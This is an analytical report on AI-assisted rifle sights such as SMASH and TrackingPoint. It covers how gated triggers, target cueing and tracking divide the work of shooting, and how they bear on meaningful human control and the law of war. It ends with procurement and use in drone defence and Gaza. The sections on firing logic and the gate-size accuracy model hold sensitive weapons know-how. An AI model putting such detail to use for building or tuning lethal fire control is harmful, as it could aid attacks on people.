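# Meaningful human control when AI assists the shooter: rifles, fire control and the law of war

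## What does meaningful human control mean, and why ask it of a rifle?

In an AI-assisted weapon, software finds, tracks or aims at targets while a person selects the target and fires. The British and US armies now buy such weapons in the form of ordinary rifles fitted with a computerised sight. The sight is a small fire-control system, which works out where a weapon must point, and sometimes when it must fire, to hit a target. Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. Campaigners and diplomats developed that demand for machines that attack without a shooter, and it is much less clear how it applies to a rifle that a soldier still holds, points and fires.

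A shot near Austin, Texas, around 2013 shows how a person and a computer can divide the work of shooting. Dara Kerr, a reporter who had picked up a gun only twice before, aimed a TrackingPoint rifle at a target 750 yards away. By Kerr's account, in Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter*, she put a white dot on the target through the scope and pressed a red button beside the trigger, after which the dot stayed on the target. When crosshairs appeared, she pulled the trigger and held it back, but the rifle didn't fire until she had moved the crosshairs onto the dot. She hit the target on her first try.

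Kerr found the target, marked it, chose to shoot and moved the rifle. The computer used the distance, angle and conditions to calculate where the barrel had to point, then released the shot. In what engineers call a guided or gated trigger, the computer holds back the shot until it predicts a hit. Kerr's pull on the trigger authorized the shot in advance, and the computer fired it a moment later.

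Soldiers now shoot in much the same way. The SMASH sight, from the Israeli firm Smart Shooter, fits on the standard British assault rifle, and British troops train with it against small drones. "You still pull the trigger, but the system fires the rifle," Lance Corporal Harry Howes, an army driver, explains in Forces News' *Airborne soldiers do some smart shooting with new sight*. The sight's software also searches the view for targets, which Kerr had to do herself, and draws a box, called a target cue, around what it finds, as Wasserbly (2023) describes in the defence publication Janes. The shooter then picks a target by pressing a switch on the front of the rifle. This is the lock-on, the command to follow that one target.

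### The steps of an engagement

In any use of force, someone or something has to detect an object, identify it, select it as the target, decide to attack, aim, fire and assess the result. Most of the confusion about rifles like these comes from treating those steps as one.

| Step | Conventional rifle | Kerr's TrackingPoint rifle | Rifle with a SMASH sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Shooter | Shooter | Software marks possible targets; the shooter may also spot them |
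| Identify | Shooter | Shooter | Shooter, with the box already on display |
| Select | Shooter | Shooter, with a button | Shooter, with the lock-on switch |
| Decide | Shooter | Shooter, by pulling the trigger | Shooter, by pulling the trigger |
| Aim | Shooter | Computer sets the aim point, shooter moves the rifle | Computer sets the aim point, shooter moves the rifle |
| Release | Shooter | Computer, while the shooter holds the trigger | Computer, when the gate is in use |
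| Assess | Shooter | Shooter | Shooter |

SMASH's software acts both before and after the shooter decides to fire. It first displays a box that draws the shooter's eye to one object in the scene. Once the shooter has decided, the computer determines when the rifle fires. TWZ's *British Army Paratroopers Get Computerized Rifle Sights To Shoot Down Drones* reports that users can configure whether the computer controls the timing of the shot, so an army can use the box without it.

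People who write about military automation often use three shorter terms, which come from the picture of combat as a loop in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the target. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon attacks by itself but that person supervises it and can stop it. A person is "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene.

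The labels are of little use in describing a weapon when person and machine share the steps. Kerr was "in the loop", but so is a sniper with a bolt-action rifle and no electronics, and so is an officer who clicks "approve" on every strike a computer proposes, although the division of work is quite different in each case. It is also unclear whether the label applies after the trigger pull, when the shooter has committed but the shot still depends on the computer.

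Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, make a similar point about larger weapons. A machine's independence can differ at each stage of the loop and for each function of the weapon, so describing its autonomy only "overall" leaves out useful detail. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, though a person has picked its target. A Samsung sentry gun finds the target with its motion detectors but does not fire by itself.

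### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a British argument about armed drones. On 26 March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law, responded with *Killer Robots* (2013), which welcomed the promise and compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, as "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the system could properly assess the requirements of the law.

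Article 36 saw that requiring "human control" alone would rule out almost nothing. Somebody always sets at least a few parameters of a mission, even for a weapon that then picks its own targets, and a government could call that control. The group used the word "meaningful" to close this gap. It also specified that people should control individual attacks, so that one approval at the start could not cover a series of attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

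The paper sets out three minimum requirements. Operators and planners need information about the area of the attack, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

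A gated rifle easily passes the test of positive action, since it doesn't fire until someone pulls the trigger. The demand for information is harder to meet. A box on a display shows where the software has found something, but not why that thing might be a target. Article 36 (2015) expressed this worry in terms that apply rather well to a rifle sight, saying that control has to amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

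The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some then took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems in general, and others took it to mean control over a weapon's critical functions. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* reports that states regularly invoke the phrase in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and that critics often call it vague and impractical.

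Meaningful human control probably appeals to states partly because they can discuss it without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means. The political theorist Christian Enemark complained to a committee of the British Parliament that the dispute over that definition keeps taking over the talks. Almost every government can endorse human control and decide later what "meaningful" requires. Article 36 also made the legal argument that states that believe in the principle have a reason to write it down, because existing treaties do not expressly require human control over each attack.

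### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The United States has used a different formula since 2012. The US Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, US officials consider "control" misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input. The officials also want to count the judgment that people exercise earlier, when they design a weapon, test it and write the rules for its use.

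The US delegation to the UN talks argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if that operator is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve what the system recommends. Article 36 used nearly the same example in 2015 to argue that control must be meaningful. The US delegation concluded instead that control is the wrong thing to ask for.

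The distinction between control and judgment is useful for rifles, whichever side one takes in the diplomatic dispute. A gated trigger takes away some control, since the shooter no longer decides exactly when the shot is fired, but it need not affect the shooter's judgment about whom or what to shoot. A target cue can weaken that judgment even though the shooter keeps every physical control, because the shooter may come to accept whatever the software marks.

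Neither formula defines how much is enough. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill of 2026 would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not spell out what this judgment would look like. An update of the directive is also pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Britain, where the argument began, has since settled on a third wording. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a reaction from British campaigners, quotes the government as ruling out systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement".

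### Why ask it of a rifle?

Nearly all of this debate has been about machines that replace the shooter. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), presented to delegates in Geneva, described the danger of a weapon that would select and engage targets by itself and so make life-and-death determinations "previously reserved for humans". A soldier's rifle with an AI-assisted sight does not fit that description, but the question of control can still arise.

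Defenders of a weapon sometimes justify it on the ground that it is not "fully autonomous". Enemark argues in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that this misses the point, because handing over more functions, even if not all of them, might already reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level. Whether a rifle sight reduces control to anywhere near that level is an open question, and answering it requires looking at the functions it takes over.

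AI fire control helps the shooter aim, as a telescopic sight does, but it can also propose a target and hold back the round. The objection that it is just a better scope is reasonable as far as aiming goes. Lawrence Keane, a spokesman for the American firearms industry, told Kerr that hunters had raised similar complaints when telescopic sights first came onto the market, and that hardly anyone hunts deer without one now. A more accurate shot also means fewer stray bullets, which is good for bystanders.

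The kind of target matters as well. British troops received SMASH to shoot at drones, where a mistake often wastes only ammunition. Smart Shooter also advertises the sight for shooting people. Its text for special forces describes a gunman behind a human shield (Smart Shooter, 2025). The shooter selects the target and commits by pulling the trigger, and the computer "makes the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". This advertising shows that the maker expects customers to want the computer's timing when a few centimetres separate a lawful target from a hostage, but it is not evidence of how well the sight performs in such a case.

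In war, such a shot falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only against combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 points out that no formula determines when harm is excessive, so a person has to judge it. Under the rule of precautions in attack, the attacker must verify targets, limit harm to civilians and cancel an attack that proves unlawful.

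Distinction depends on identifying and selecting the target, and a target cue may influence both steps. The duty to cancel an attack still applies during the held-shot interval, the time between the trigger pull and the discharge, when a hostage can move or a fighter can drop a weapon.

AI-assisted rifles raise three questions. Does the shooter keep real control over the shot? If the shot wrongly kills someone, can anyone fairly be held responsible? And does the technology make armies more willing to field people with less training?

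*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats human control as a chain of judgments by designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators have in some ways the least control of the three. For a rifle, the chain runs from the engineers who determined which shapes the sight draws a box around, through the officers who issued the sight and chose its settings, to a soldier who may know little about those decisions. This complicates accountability, because the soldier who pulls the trigger is the easiest to blame for an error but may not have had the most influence over it.

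The question about training arises from what users and sellers like about these systems. TrackingPoint's firearms specialist, a lifelong competitive shooter, told Kerr that with the rifle she could be hitting a target at 750 yards within half an hour. Warrant Officer Joe Cooke, who runs small-arms training for the British airborne brigade, told Forces News that medics and signallers on the SMASH course, who use their rifles less than infantry do, were "shooting with an accuracy that they have never achieved before". In Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones*, an RAF officer says that users have up to an 80% chance of hitting a drone with the first round, provided they are trained, compared with zero with a conventional sight.

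These are impressions from a firing range and figures from people with an interest in the product, so they deserve some caution. They also cover only marksmanship, which is one part of what a soldier has to learn. An army that needs fewer hours to teach it could use the time saved to teach soldiers when to hold fire, or it could deploy them sooner.

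## How does an AI-assisted rifle decide when to fire?

Once a soldier with a SMASH sight has locked on to a target and pulled the trigger, the computer predicts many times a second where a bullet fired now would go and where the target will be when the bullet arrives. It releases the shot when the two positions are close enough. The maximum allowed distance between them is a setting that affects both the chance of a hit and how long the soldier waits with the trigger held back.

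The inventor, Ehrlich (2018), describes the method in *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm*, a patent that Smart Shooter owns. Inventors list many options in a patent to protect them, whether or not anyone builds them, so the patent is a good guide to the principle but a less reliable one to the exact features of the sights that soldiers carry.

### The steps of a SMASH shot

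To detect a target, an image processor first searches the sight's camera feed for things that stand out from the scene. In Ehrlich's design, something can stand out by its distinct outline, its movement, heat above some threshold, or its resemblance to a stored shape such as a person or a tank. Movement is especially useful. The processor fixes on still objects, such as a building or a tree, and treats anything that moves against them as a potential target. Forces News reports that the turning rotors of a quadcopter, or the oscillation of a fixed-wing drone, make the box appear.

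The first alert can also come from outside the rifle. According to Calibre Defence's *DSEI UK 2025* (2025), a battle management system in a 2025 trial sent targeting data to a SMASH sight through an Android app.

Next the shooter holds down a button while the software searches for targets, then releases it to lock on to one. *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020) describes a company demonstrator showing the reporter this step. Locking on doesn't require precise aim. In Ehrlich's design, each potential target has a selectable zone larger than its outline, and the display highlights the target nearest to the aim point. If the shooter locks on anywhere in the zone, the system typically moves the lock to the centre of the object or, for a person, perhaps to the centre of the chest.

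This makes a small or moving target much easier to select. It also means the shooter picks out a person or thing and the software picks the exact point to hit. If two people are standing close together, the shooter has to check which of them the display has highlighted. The shooter can also lock on to something the software has not marked.

After lock-on, the software follows the target from one video frame to the next. If the target disappears behind an obstacle, the tracker can estimate its path and pick it up again on the other side. Ehrlich suggests using face recognition to help when one target crosses another, or when somebody ducks out of sight and reappears at a window. This implies that a tracker without face recognition could pick up the wrong person.

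While the system tracks the target, it also calculates the bullet's path. A bullet drops as it flies, so the computer needs the range, which it can measure with a laser or estimate from the target's apparent size. It then adjusts for range, wind and slope. If the target is moving, it also works out the lead, which is how far ahead of the target to aim. For example, a bullet averaging 800 metres per second takes an eighth of a second to cover 100 metres. In that time, someone running across the line of fire at 4 metres per second moves half a metre, which is enough for a shot aimed without lead to miss the body.

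The display now shows the shooter where to put the crosshairs. The shooter pulls the trigger, holds it and moves the rifle towards that mark. When the aim is close enough, the computer releases the shot.

Descriptions differ on who or what fires the weapon at that moment. Magana (2025) writes in a photo caption, *U.S. Army tests new anti-drone tech in Project Flytrap*, that the lock-on functions "fire automatically". Smart Shooter advertises "an automatic targeting and firing system for small arms" on its home page, *It's not a standard rifle Optic*. In *Drone busting* (Lange, 2025), instructors at the US military's counter-drone school explain more carefully that the computer signals the grip once a hit is likely, and only then can the soldier finish pulling the trigger. A British soldier similarly told Fiorenza, in *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system*, that the system releases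 the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible.

Ehrlich's patent covers both arrangements. In a weapon with electronic firing, the processor sends a signal to fire. In a weapon with a mechanical trigger, it stops blocking the trigger. The instructors' version probably describes the US Army's sights better, since it comes from people who teach the equipment and explains what happens at the grip. If so, the weapon fires only if the soldier is holding the trigger when the computer releases it, so letting go during the wait should prevent the shot.

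The soldier can also fire without the computer's help. Cox's demonstrator said that the shooter can ignore the lock at any time, for instance to shoot quickly at something close. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), a brochure for a current model, advertises an instant switch to a basic aiming dot. Ehrlich describes a weapon that still works as an ordinary firearm when the battery runs low or the electronics fail. The gate therefore improves the timing of a shot when the soldier wants that, but it cannot stop the soldier from firing without it.

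### How close is close enough?

The computer releases the shot when the predicted point of impact falls inside a permitted zone around the aim point. Ehrlich calls this zone the "epsilon area", presumably after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a small tolerance.

Ehrlich writes that earlier aiming systems used a fixed tolerance with a fixed shape, such as a circle. The epsilon area instead follows the outline of the target. It can be large when the target is near, the air is still and the shooter is steady, but it shrinks in worse conditions, and the shooter then has to wait until the aim is better.

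The patent expresses the tolerance as a percentage of the target's visible area. At 50%, the aim must fall within a zone half the size of the target. At 150%, the zone is one and a half times the size of the target, so the computer would release some shots aimed slightly outside the target. The setting can depend on the purpose of the shot. Ehrlich proposes a small zone for sniping and other settings for covering fire and returning fire, when shooting soon may matter more than hitting with the first round.

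Some of these adjustments conflict. Ehrlich suggests loosening the tolerance when the target moves quickly, because otherwise the rifle might never fire. Ehrlich also suggests adjusting it when other things are moving in the background, to lower the risk of hitting civilians or friendly soldiers. Both conditions apply when a gunman runs through a crowd, so an engineer, or an officer choosing a mode, has to decide in advance which adjustment takes priority.

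The computer can ensure that the aim was within the tolerance when the shot was fired, but not that the wind estimate was right, the round flew true or the target kept moving as predicted. The demonstrator's phrase "a guaranteed hit", which Cox reports, is therefore too strong. Smart Shooter advertises "greater user control over parameters" in the SMASH 3000 but doesn't list them, so what counts as "a hit" may also vary between units with the same sight.

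### What the gate gains, and how long it takes

A simplified example shows why holding back the shot can help so much. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

Suppose the target is a disc with a radius R of 0.15 metres, and the shooter is standing without support. The aim wanders around the centre of the disc, with a standard deviation σ of 0.30 metres both horizontally and vertically. If the shooter fires at a random moment, with perfect ammunition, the chance of a hit is:

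1 − exp(−R²/2σ²) = 1 − exp(−0.125) ≈ 12%

If the rifle has a gate that releases the shot only when the aim is within 0.10 metres of the centre, two sources of error remain. The aim may be anywhere inside the gate, and the ammunition scatters, here with an assumed standard deviation of 0.06 metres in each direction. Averaging over both gives a hit chance of about 84%. The shooter is no steadier than before, but the gate blocks most of the badly aimed shots.

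The drawback is the held-shot interval, the delay before the rifle fires. The aim is inside this gate only about 5.4% of the time (1 − exp(−0.10²/2σ²)). If the aim took ten independent positions every second, it would take 18.5 positions on average to land in the gate, so the mean wait would be about 1.9 seconds. Half of the shots would come within about 1.3 seconds, but one in ten would take more than 4 seconds.

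A designer can exchange accuracy for speed by changing the size of the gate:

| Gate radius | Chance of a hit | Mean held-shot interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m (the whole target) | 69% | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.10 m | 84% | 1.9 seconds |
| 0.05 m | 93% | about 7 seconds |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one adds a few points of accuracy, which removes more than half of the misses, but it makes the soldier wait almost four times as long.

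The assumption of ten independent positions per second is generous. "Shooter wobble" runs at 1.5 cycles per second, according to a briefing in the archive of NDIA, the American defence industry association, so the aim hardly changes in a tenth of a second. With three independent positions per second, roughly one for each half-swing, the mean wait for the 0.10-metre gate would be about 6 seconds. But a real shooter sees the mark on the display and steers towards it, which should shorten the wait considerably.

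The model also assumes that the rifle fires when its aim is at a random point inside the gate. A rifle that fired the instant its aim crossed the gate's edge would hit only about 72% of the time in this example. A designer could make up for this with a smaller gate, or by predicting the barrel's movement as well as the target's, which Ehrlich also proposes.

Real waits can be much longer than these averages. An instructor at the American school told Lange that it can take "from a few seconds up to two minutes". The students there mostly shoot at balloons hanging from drones, which are small and swing about, so two minutes may be a poor guide to the wait when the target is a person standing at 100 metres. But the wait has no natural limit, because the rifle does not fire until the aim and the prediction agree, however long the soldier holds the trigger.

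### Other ways to divide the work

Wobble is the largest error in the example, and rifle makers handle it in different ways. SMASH and TrackingPoint delay the shot until the wobbling aim passes through the right place. AimLock, an American development project, moves the barrel to cancel the wobble. The US Army's XM157 sight corrects only the calculation of where to aim, and the soldier has to control the wobble.

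The shooter of a TrackingPoint rifle presses the same button twice, according to Recoil. The first press measures the range. The crosshairs then change colour and drop on the screen, because the barrel has to point higher to allow for the bullet's fall. The second press "tags" the point the shooter wants to hit, and the software follows that point by recognising the pixels around it. The shooter then starts to squeeze the trigger, and the system uses more than 40 variables to mark in red where to aim, as C4ISRNET (2018) reported from an industry range day. The rifle fires when the crosshairs meet the mark, as it did in Kerr's test near Austin.

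TrackingPoint releases the shot on the same principle as SMASH, but its shooter makes more of the decisions. In these accounts, no software proposes targets. The shooter also tags a particular point, and so decides where on the target the bullet should go.

AimLock shifts aiming from the shooter to the weapon. In the U.S. Army's *Automatic targeting system sets sights on improving hit probability*, project manager Terence Rice says the idea came from hunting and lets people fire from unsupported positions. The army's stated aim is to "translate a shooter's intent into perfect execution every time". The NDIA briefing describes a moving-barrel weapon of this kind, in which the soldier holds an outer carriage with the grips, stock and optics while the barrel moves separately inside it. Software tracks the target, and motors move the barrel to keep it on target as the soldier's hands shake.

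A shooter with such a weapon could in principle fire almost at once, without waiting for the aim to drift into place. The drawback is that the barrel no longer points exactly where the soldier is pointing the weapon. It is also unclear from these descriptions whether the soldier or the computer releases the shot.

The XM157 does the least of the four. *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), lists its parts: a magnifying optic, a laser rangefinder, aiming lasers, environmental sensors, a ballistic calculator, a compass, a wireless link and a display overlay. None of the listed parts tracks a target or blocks the trigger. The sight measures the range and conditions, calculates the correction and shows it to the soldier, who can follow or ignore it and decides when to fire.

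In the worked example, a perfect sight of this kind would still leave the standing shooter with a hit chance of about 12%, because calculation errors were not causing the misses. The sight helps most at long range, where a small error in distance or wind causes a clear miss, and when the soldier can rest the weapon on something. According to Cox, Smart Shooter competed to supply this sight, using technology similar to SMASH. The army instead chose the XM157, made by Vortex Optics.

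| Step | SMASH | TrackingPoint | AimLock | XM157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a possible target | Software or shooter | Shooter | Unclear | Shooter |
| Identify it | Shooter | Shooter | Shooter | Shooter |
| Select it | Shooter, with the lock-on | Shooter, by tagging a point | Shooter | Shooter |
| Follow it | Computer | Computer | Computer | Shooter |
| Calculate where to aim | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |
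| Point the barrel | Shooter | Shooter | Shooter roughly, motors precisely | Shooter |
| Release the shot | Computer, while the shooter holds the trigger; shooter alone in ordinary fire | Computer, while the shooter holds the trigger | Unclear | Shooter |

In every column of the table, the shooter identifies the target. The row for finding a target is almost as important, because SMASH is the only one of the four systems known to draw the shooter's attention to something before the shooter has chosen it.

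### Claimed and measured performance

The highest hit rate quoted for SMASH is 95%. Gramegna (2026), in *SMASH2000*, attributes the figure to the company and adds that it supposedly covers shooters who are exhausted, stressed or under fire. Calibre Defence repeats the figure for small drones and assumes it applies at 100 to 200 metres. Neither account gives the number of shots, who fired them or the conditions.

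Smart Shooter's own brochure for the SMASH 3000 gives a more modest first-round hit rate of 80% on moving targets at 100 metres, for shooters standing without support. The comparison figures for an ordinary red-dot sight are 20% and 0%. The company labels these "sample test results" and does not say how many people took part, how many rounds they fired, or how large or fast the targets were.

The RAF officer's estimate of "up to 80%" for a trained user fits the brochure fairly well, as does the Israeli military's statement, reported by Gramegna, that the sight quadrupled soldiers' chances of hitting. But it is hard to tell whether these are separate measurements or the company's own numbers repeated by its customers. The officer's figure is also an upper limit and applies to airborne targets.

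In a Dutch army trial, soldiers fired at 67 drones over two days in harsh weather, at ranges of up to 200 metres, according to Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials*. The maker reported that they hit every drone, using up to three locked shots per drone. This result is compatible with the 80% figure. If each shot had an 80% chance of hitting, independently of the others, soldiers would hit all 67 drones within three shots about 58% of the time. Even at 65% per shot, they would do so in about one trial in twenty. The result is good evidence that the sight works against drones at those distances, provided the maker reported it fully, but it doesn't show that 95% of first shots hit.

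All of these figures probably count only shots fired. A gated rifle delays many shots that would have missed, and some of those delays must end with the target gone and no shot fired. For a soldier facing an attack drone, a more useful figure would be the share of lock-ons that end in a hit before the drone arrives, but none of these sources gives it.

The stated ranges vary too, partly because they refer to different models. For the SMASH 3000, which does not magnify, Smart Shooter gives daytime ranges of 300 metres against ground targets and 100 metres against small drones. Fiorenza quotes a company claim of 250 metres by day and 100 metres by night against drones for the system Britain bought. Calibre Defence mentions a drone engagement at 400 metres, but thinks the sight was probably on a heavy machine gun. If 100 metres is the SMASH 3000's limit against small drones, the maker's own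 brochure does not support a 95% hit rate at 100 to 200 metres.

Official testing has added little on this point. Army Reserve specialists assessed SMASH at a large exercise in Mississippi in June 2026. In *75th USARIC Technology Assessment Teams evaluate C-sUAS at OSJ 26*, Yates (2026) writes that the sight has technology to "guarantee first-round hits", but the article contains soldiers' impressions and no hit figures.

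The evidence for TrackingPoint is even weaker. Kerr's article in Scientific American describes a rifle that lets almost anyone hit targets at up to 1,000 yards with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Kerr's own shot at 750 yards hit, but one shot in a demonstration with the company's guide is very little evidence of the rifle's hit rate.

The XM157 has had the most independent scrutiny, with mixed results. In DOT&E's report for the 2024 financial year, soldiers rated the sight's usability as "below average/failing", and the army's new rifle, with the sight mounted, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The army then made technical improvements, and the following year's report was somewhat better. Soldiers consistently passed their shooting qualification and could engage targets at extended distances, although complaints about the sight's ergonomics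 persisted. The Pentagon released that report in March 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *DOT&E Report on Next Generation Squad Weapons, Ammunition and Fire Control* (2026).

According to that second report, most of the new automatic rifles carrying the sight also "did not retain zero" in the operational assessment or the airborne test. A weapon's zero is the alignment between its sight and its barrel. If that alignment slips, shots can miss even when the computer calculates the aim point correctly. The test office published no hit rates, so the effect on accuracy is unclear.

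The finding concerns the XM157, but a gated rifle depends on its zero in the same way. If the zero had shifted, SMASH would still hold the shot until it calculated a hit, then release it in the wrong direction. In the hostage scene that Smart Shooter advertises, a shot a few centimetres off could hit the hostage.

### What the software does not establish

None of these steps establishes whether a tracked person is a lawful target. The detector responds to shape, movement and heat. A farmer crossing a field matches those criteria as well as an enemy soldier does, and so does a wounded fighter crawling away. Scott Thompson, Smart Shooter's head of US operations, told Schogol (2026), in *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, that SMASH tracks the target and times the shot once "the user identifies the target", with or without the detection system's guidance.

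Ehrlich's patent includes ideas for sorting people. Before a hostage rescue, a user could load photographs of faces and mark them as friend or foe. Special sensors could recognise the fabric of a uniform, and the system could show the positions of friendly troops and block fire at them. The brochure for the SMASH 3000 lists none of these functions. They also would not be enough to determine whether a person may lawfully be attacked. A matching face or uniform shows who someone may be, but the law protects a soldier in enemy uniform who is surrendering.

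Under other options in the patent, the software would do more of the target selection. It could rank a close, moving target above a distant or static one, or lock on automatically to the nearest potential target after each shot. In one mode for soldiers who are charging, the shooter would not lock on to a target. The computer would permit fire only at "serious" or "suspicious" targets, which it would identify by signs such as movement, heat or muzzle flash. Nothing here shows that Smart Shooter has fielded these modes. But they use much the same camera, processor and trigger mechanism as the ordinary mode, so the division of work in the table depends on the software as well as the hardware.

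The computer can predict a hit on an unlawful target just as reliably as on a lawful one. The tracker follows a person's position and speed. If a fighter drops a weapon and raises both hands while the computer is holding the shot, the tracker can stay locked on, and standing still makes the fighter easier to hit. To prevent the shot, the soldier has to notice the change and let go of the trigger before the computer fires.

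## Who uses these systems, and against what?

Most armies that buy the SMASH sight say they want it for shooting down small drones, a use that raises no question of surrender. But the sight can also track people, and Smart Shooter advertises it for that. Israeli soldiers have carried it into close combat in Gaza. Israel has also put the technology on remote-controlled mounts, including one above a street in Hebron.

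### Who has bought the sight

The largest deal so far is with the United States. On 29 September 2026 JIATF-401, the Pentagon task force that coordinates defences against small drones, announced a 36-month contract with a ceiling of $150 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*. The contract supports Domestic Shield, a programme to protect US forces, bases and critical infrastructure. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) notes that the task force has not committed to spending the full amount and will set quantities order by order. The ceiling is still very large for Smart Shooter, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 million.

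In an earlier order, in March 2026, the task force bought 210 sights and a trailer of radars and cameras for $6.1 million, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Orders 210 SMASH 2000LE and Cerberus XL Counter-Drone Systems*. Smart Shooter's share was about $2.4 million, with options worth another $2.3 million, according to a company statement in EDR Magazine's *Smart Shooter expands U.S. Defense activity with first JIATF-401 order* (2026). Smart Shooter's share comes to about $11,000 per sight, including spare parts and training, or $22,000 if the 210 sights include those covered by the options. At those prices, $150 million would buy about 7,000 to 13,000 sights.

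The table lists the main US orders of 2025 and 2026. The other figures come from Smart Shooter's *In the Press* (a list of news coverage with dates), Schogol's report on the army's order, and a company release in sUAS News, *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract* (2026).

| Reported | Buyer | Sights | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Marine Corps | 84 | Not stated | Smart Shooter |
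| June 2025 | Army | Not stated | $13 million | Smart Shooter |
| March 2026 | JIATF-401 | 210 | $2.4 million, plus $2.3 million in options | EDR Magazine |
| May 2026 | Army | Not stated | $10.7 million | Schogol |
| June 2026 | Navy | Not stated | $1.8 million | sUAS News |
| June 2026 | Marine Corps | Not stated | $3.4 million, plus $2.4 million in options | sUAS News |
| September 2026 | JIATF-401 | Depends on later orders | Up to $150 million | Globes |

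Smart Shooter says the US military already uses thousands of its sights. The quantities in the table add up to only 294. The army's two orders would cover perhaps 1,100 to 2,100 more if the army paid the same prices as the task force, and US forces had also bought sights before 2025. The company's figure is plausible, but the published quantities don't confirm it.

Britain started earlier, in June 2023, when the Ministry of Defence ordered 225 sights for its highest-readiness units under a £4.6 million contract, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*. By the middle of 2024 the total was about 500. Janes reported, in an item on Smart Shooter's list, that the airborne brigade was getting one sight per platoon. A platoon has around 30 soldiers, so most of the brigade still had ordinary sights.

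The same list includes a German order for hundreds more sights in February 2025 and an order for hundreds from an unnamed Asia-Pacific customer that August. Australia has so far paid only for an evaluation. Its military will assess the sight as part of an interim set of anti-drone equipment for soldiers on foot, according to Egozi's *AI-Powered SMASH 3000 Fire Control System Selected for Australian Army Counter-Drone Evaluation*.

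### Drones and people

The case for using the sight against drones is fairly strong, because other defences don't stop every drone. Jamming, for example, doesn't stop drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, since they need no radio link. In the US Army's layered defence, Schogol explains, larger equipment attacks drones far from the troops, and soldiers with smart scopes shoot at the ones that get through.

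According to TWZ, Smart Shooter originally developed its sights to help soldiers shoot accurately when stressed or exhausted. It still sells them for that purpose, as well as for shooting down drones. Michal Mor, the chief executive, told The Washington Post in *Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war* (2026) that the product helps in hitting anything from a sniper running across a rooftop to a tiny drone. The Asia-Pacific customer's order covers both drone defence and "precision engagement of ground targets".

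A buyer's stated purpose also does little to limit how soldiers use the sight. It is mounted on an ordinary rifle, so a soldier who carries it to shoot drones will still have it when an enemy soldier appears. An army could forbid using the lock-on against people, or ask for software that can't lock on to them, but none of the announcements of US and British orders mentions such a restriction.

The American trial in Syria is weak evidence that US forces have used the sight in combat, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that they have. US Special Operations Command bought 98 sights in March 2019 to evaluate them as a defence against drones, according to its statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli-made Smart Shooter system seen in Syria*. In 2020 the command confirmed to Task & Purpose that its forces were testing them in Syria, where photographs showed troops with the sights at the At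 Tanf garrison. According to The War Zone's *Special Operators In Syria Are First American Unit To Use Computerized Sights*, the photographs come from a familiarisation range, and one shows a soldier shooting at a box hanging from a small drone. The troops may also have carried the sights on patrol, but these accounts contain no indication that they shot at people with them.

Israel's use of the sight against people is much better documented, though mostly in general terms. The sight entered Israeli service in 2018. That year the defence ministry ordered 2,250 for infantry and elite units, according to Who Profits, a research group that campaigns against companies involved in the occupation of Palestinian territory. It also says soldiers first used the sight during the 2018 protests at the Gaza barrier, but doesn't say what they shot at.

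Statements made during the war in Gaza were more explicit. On 18 December, the Israeli military announced on its website that the army had brought SMASH to the battlefield, and named both explosive-carrying drones and "terrorists" as threats that troops had to fire on (IDF, 2023). The news site Ynet reported that month that the sight was particularly effective against drones, and against Hamas fighters in face-to-face combat. According to Who Profits, Smart Shooter posted a photograph of three soldiers aiming at a building in Gaza, with a caption about "transforming Close Quarter Combat scenarios".

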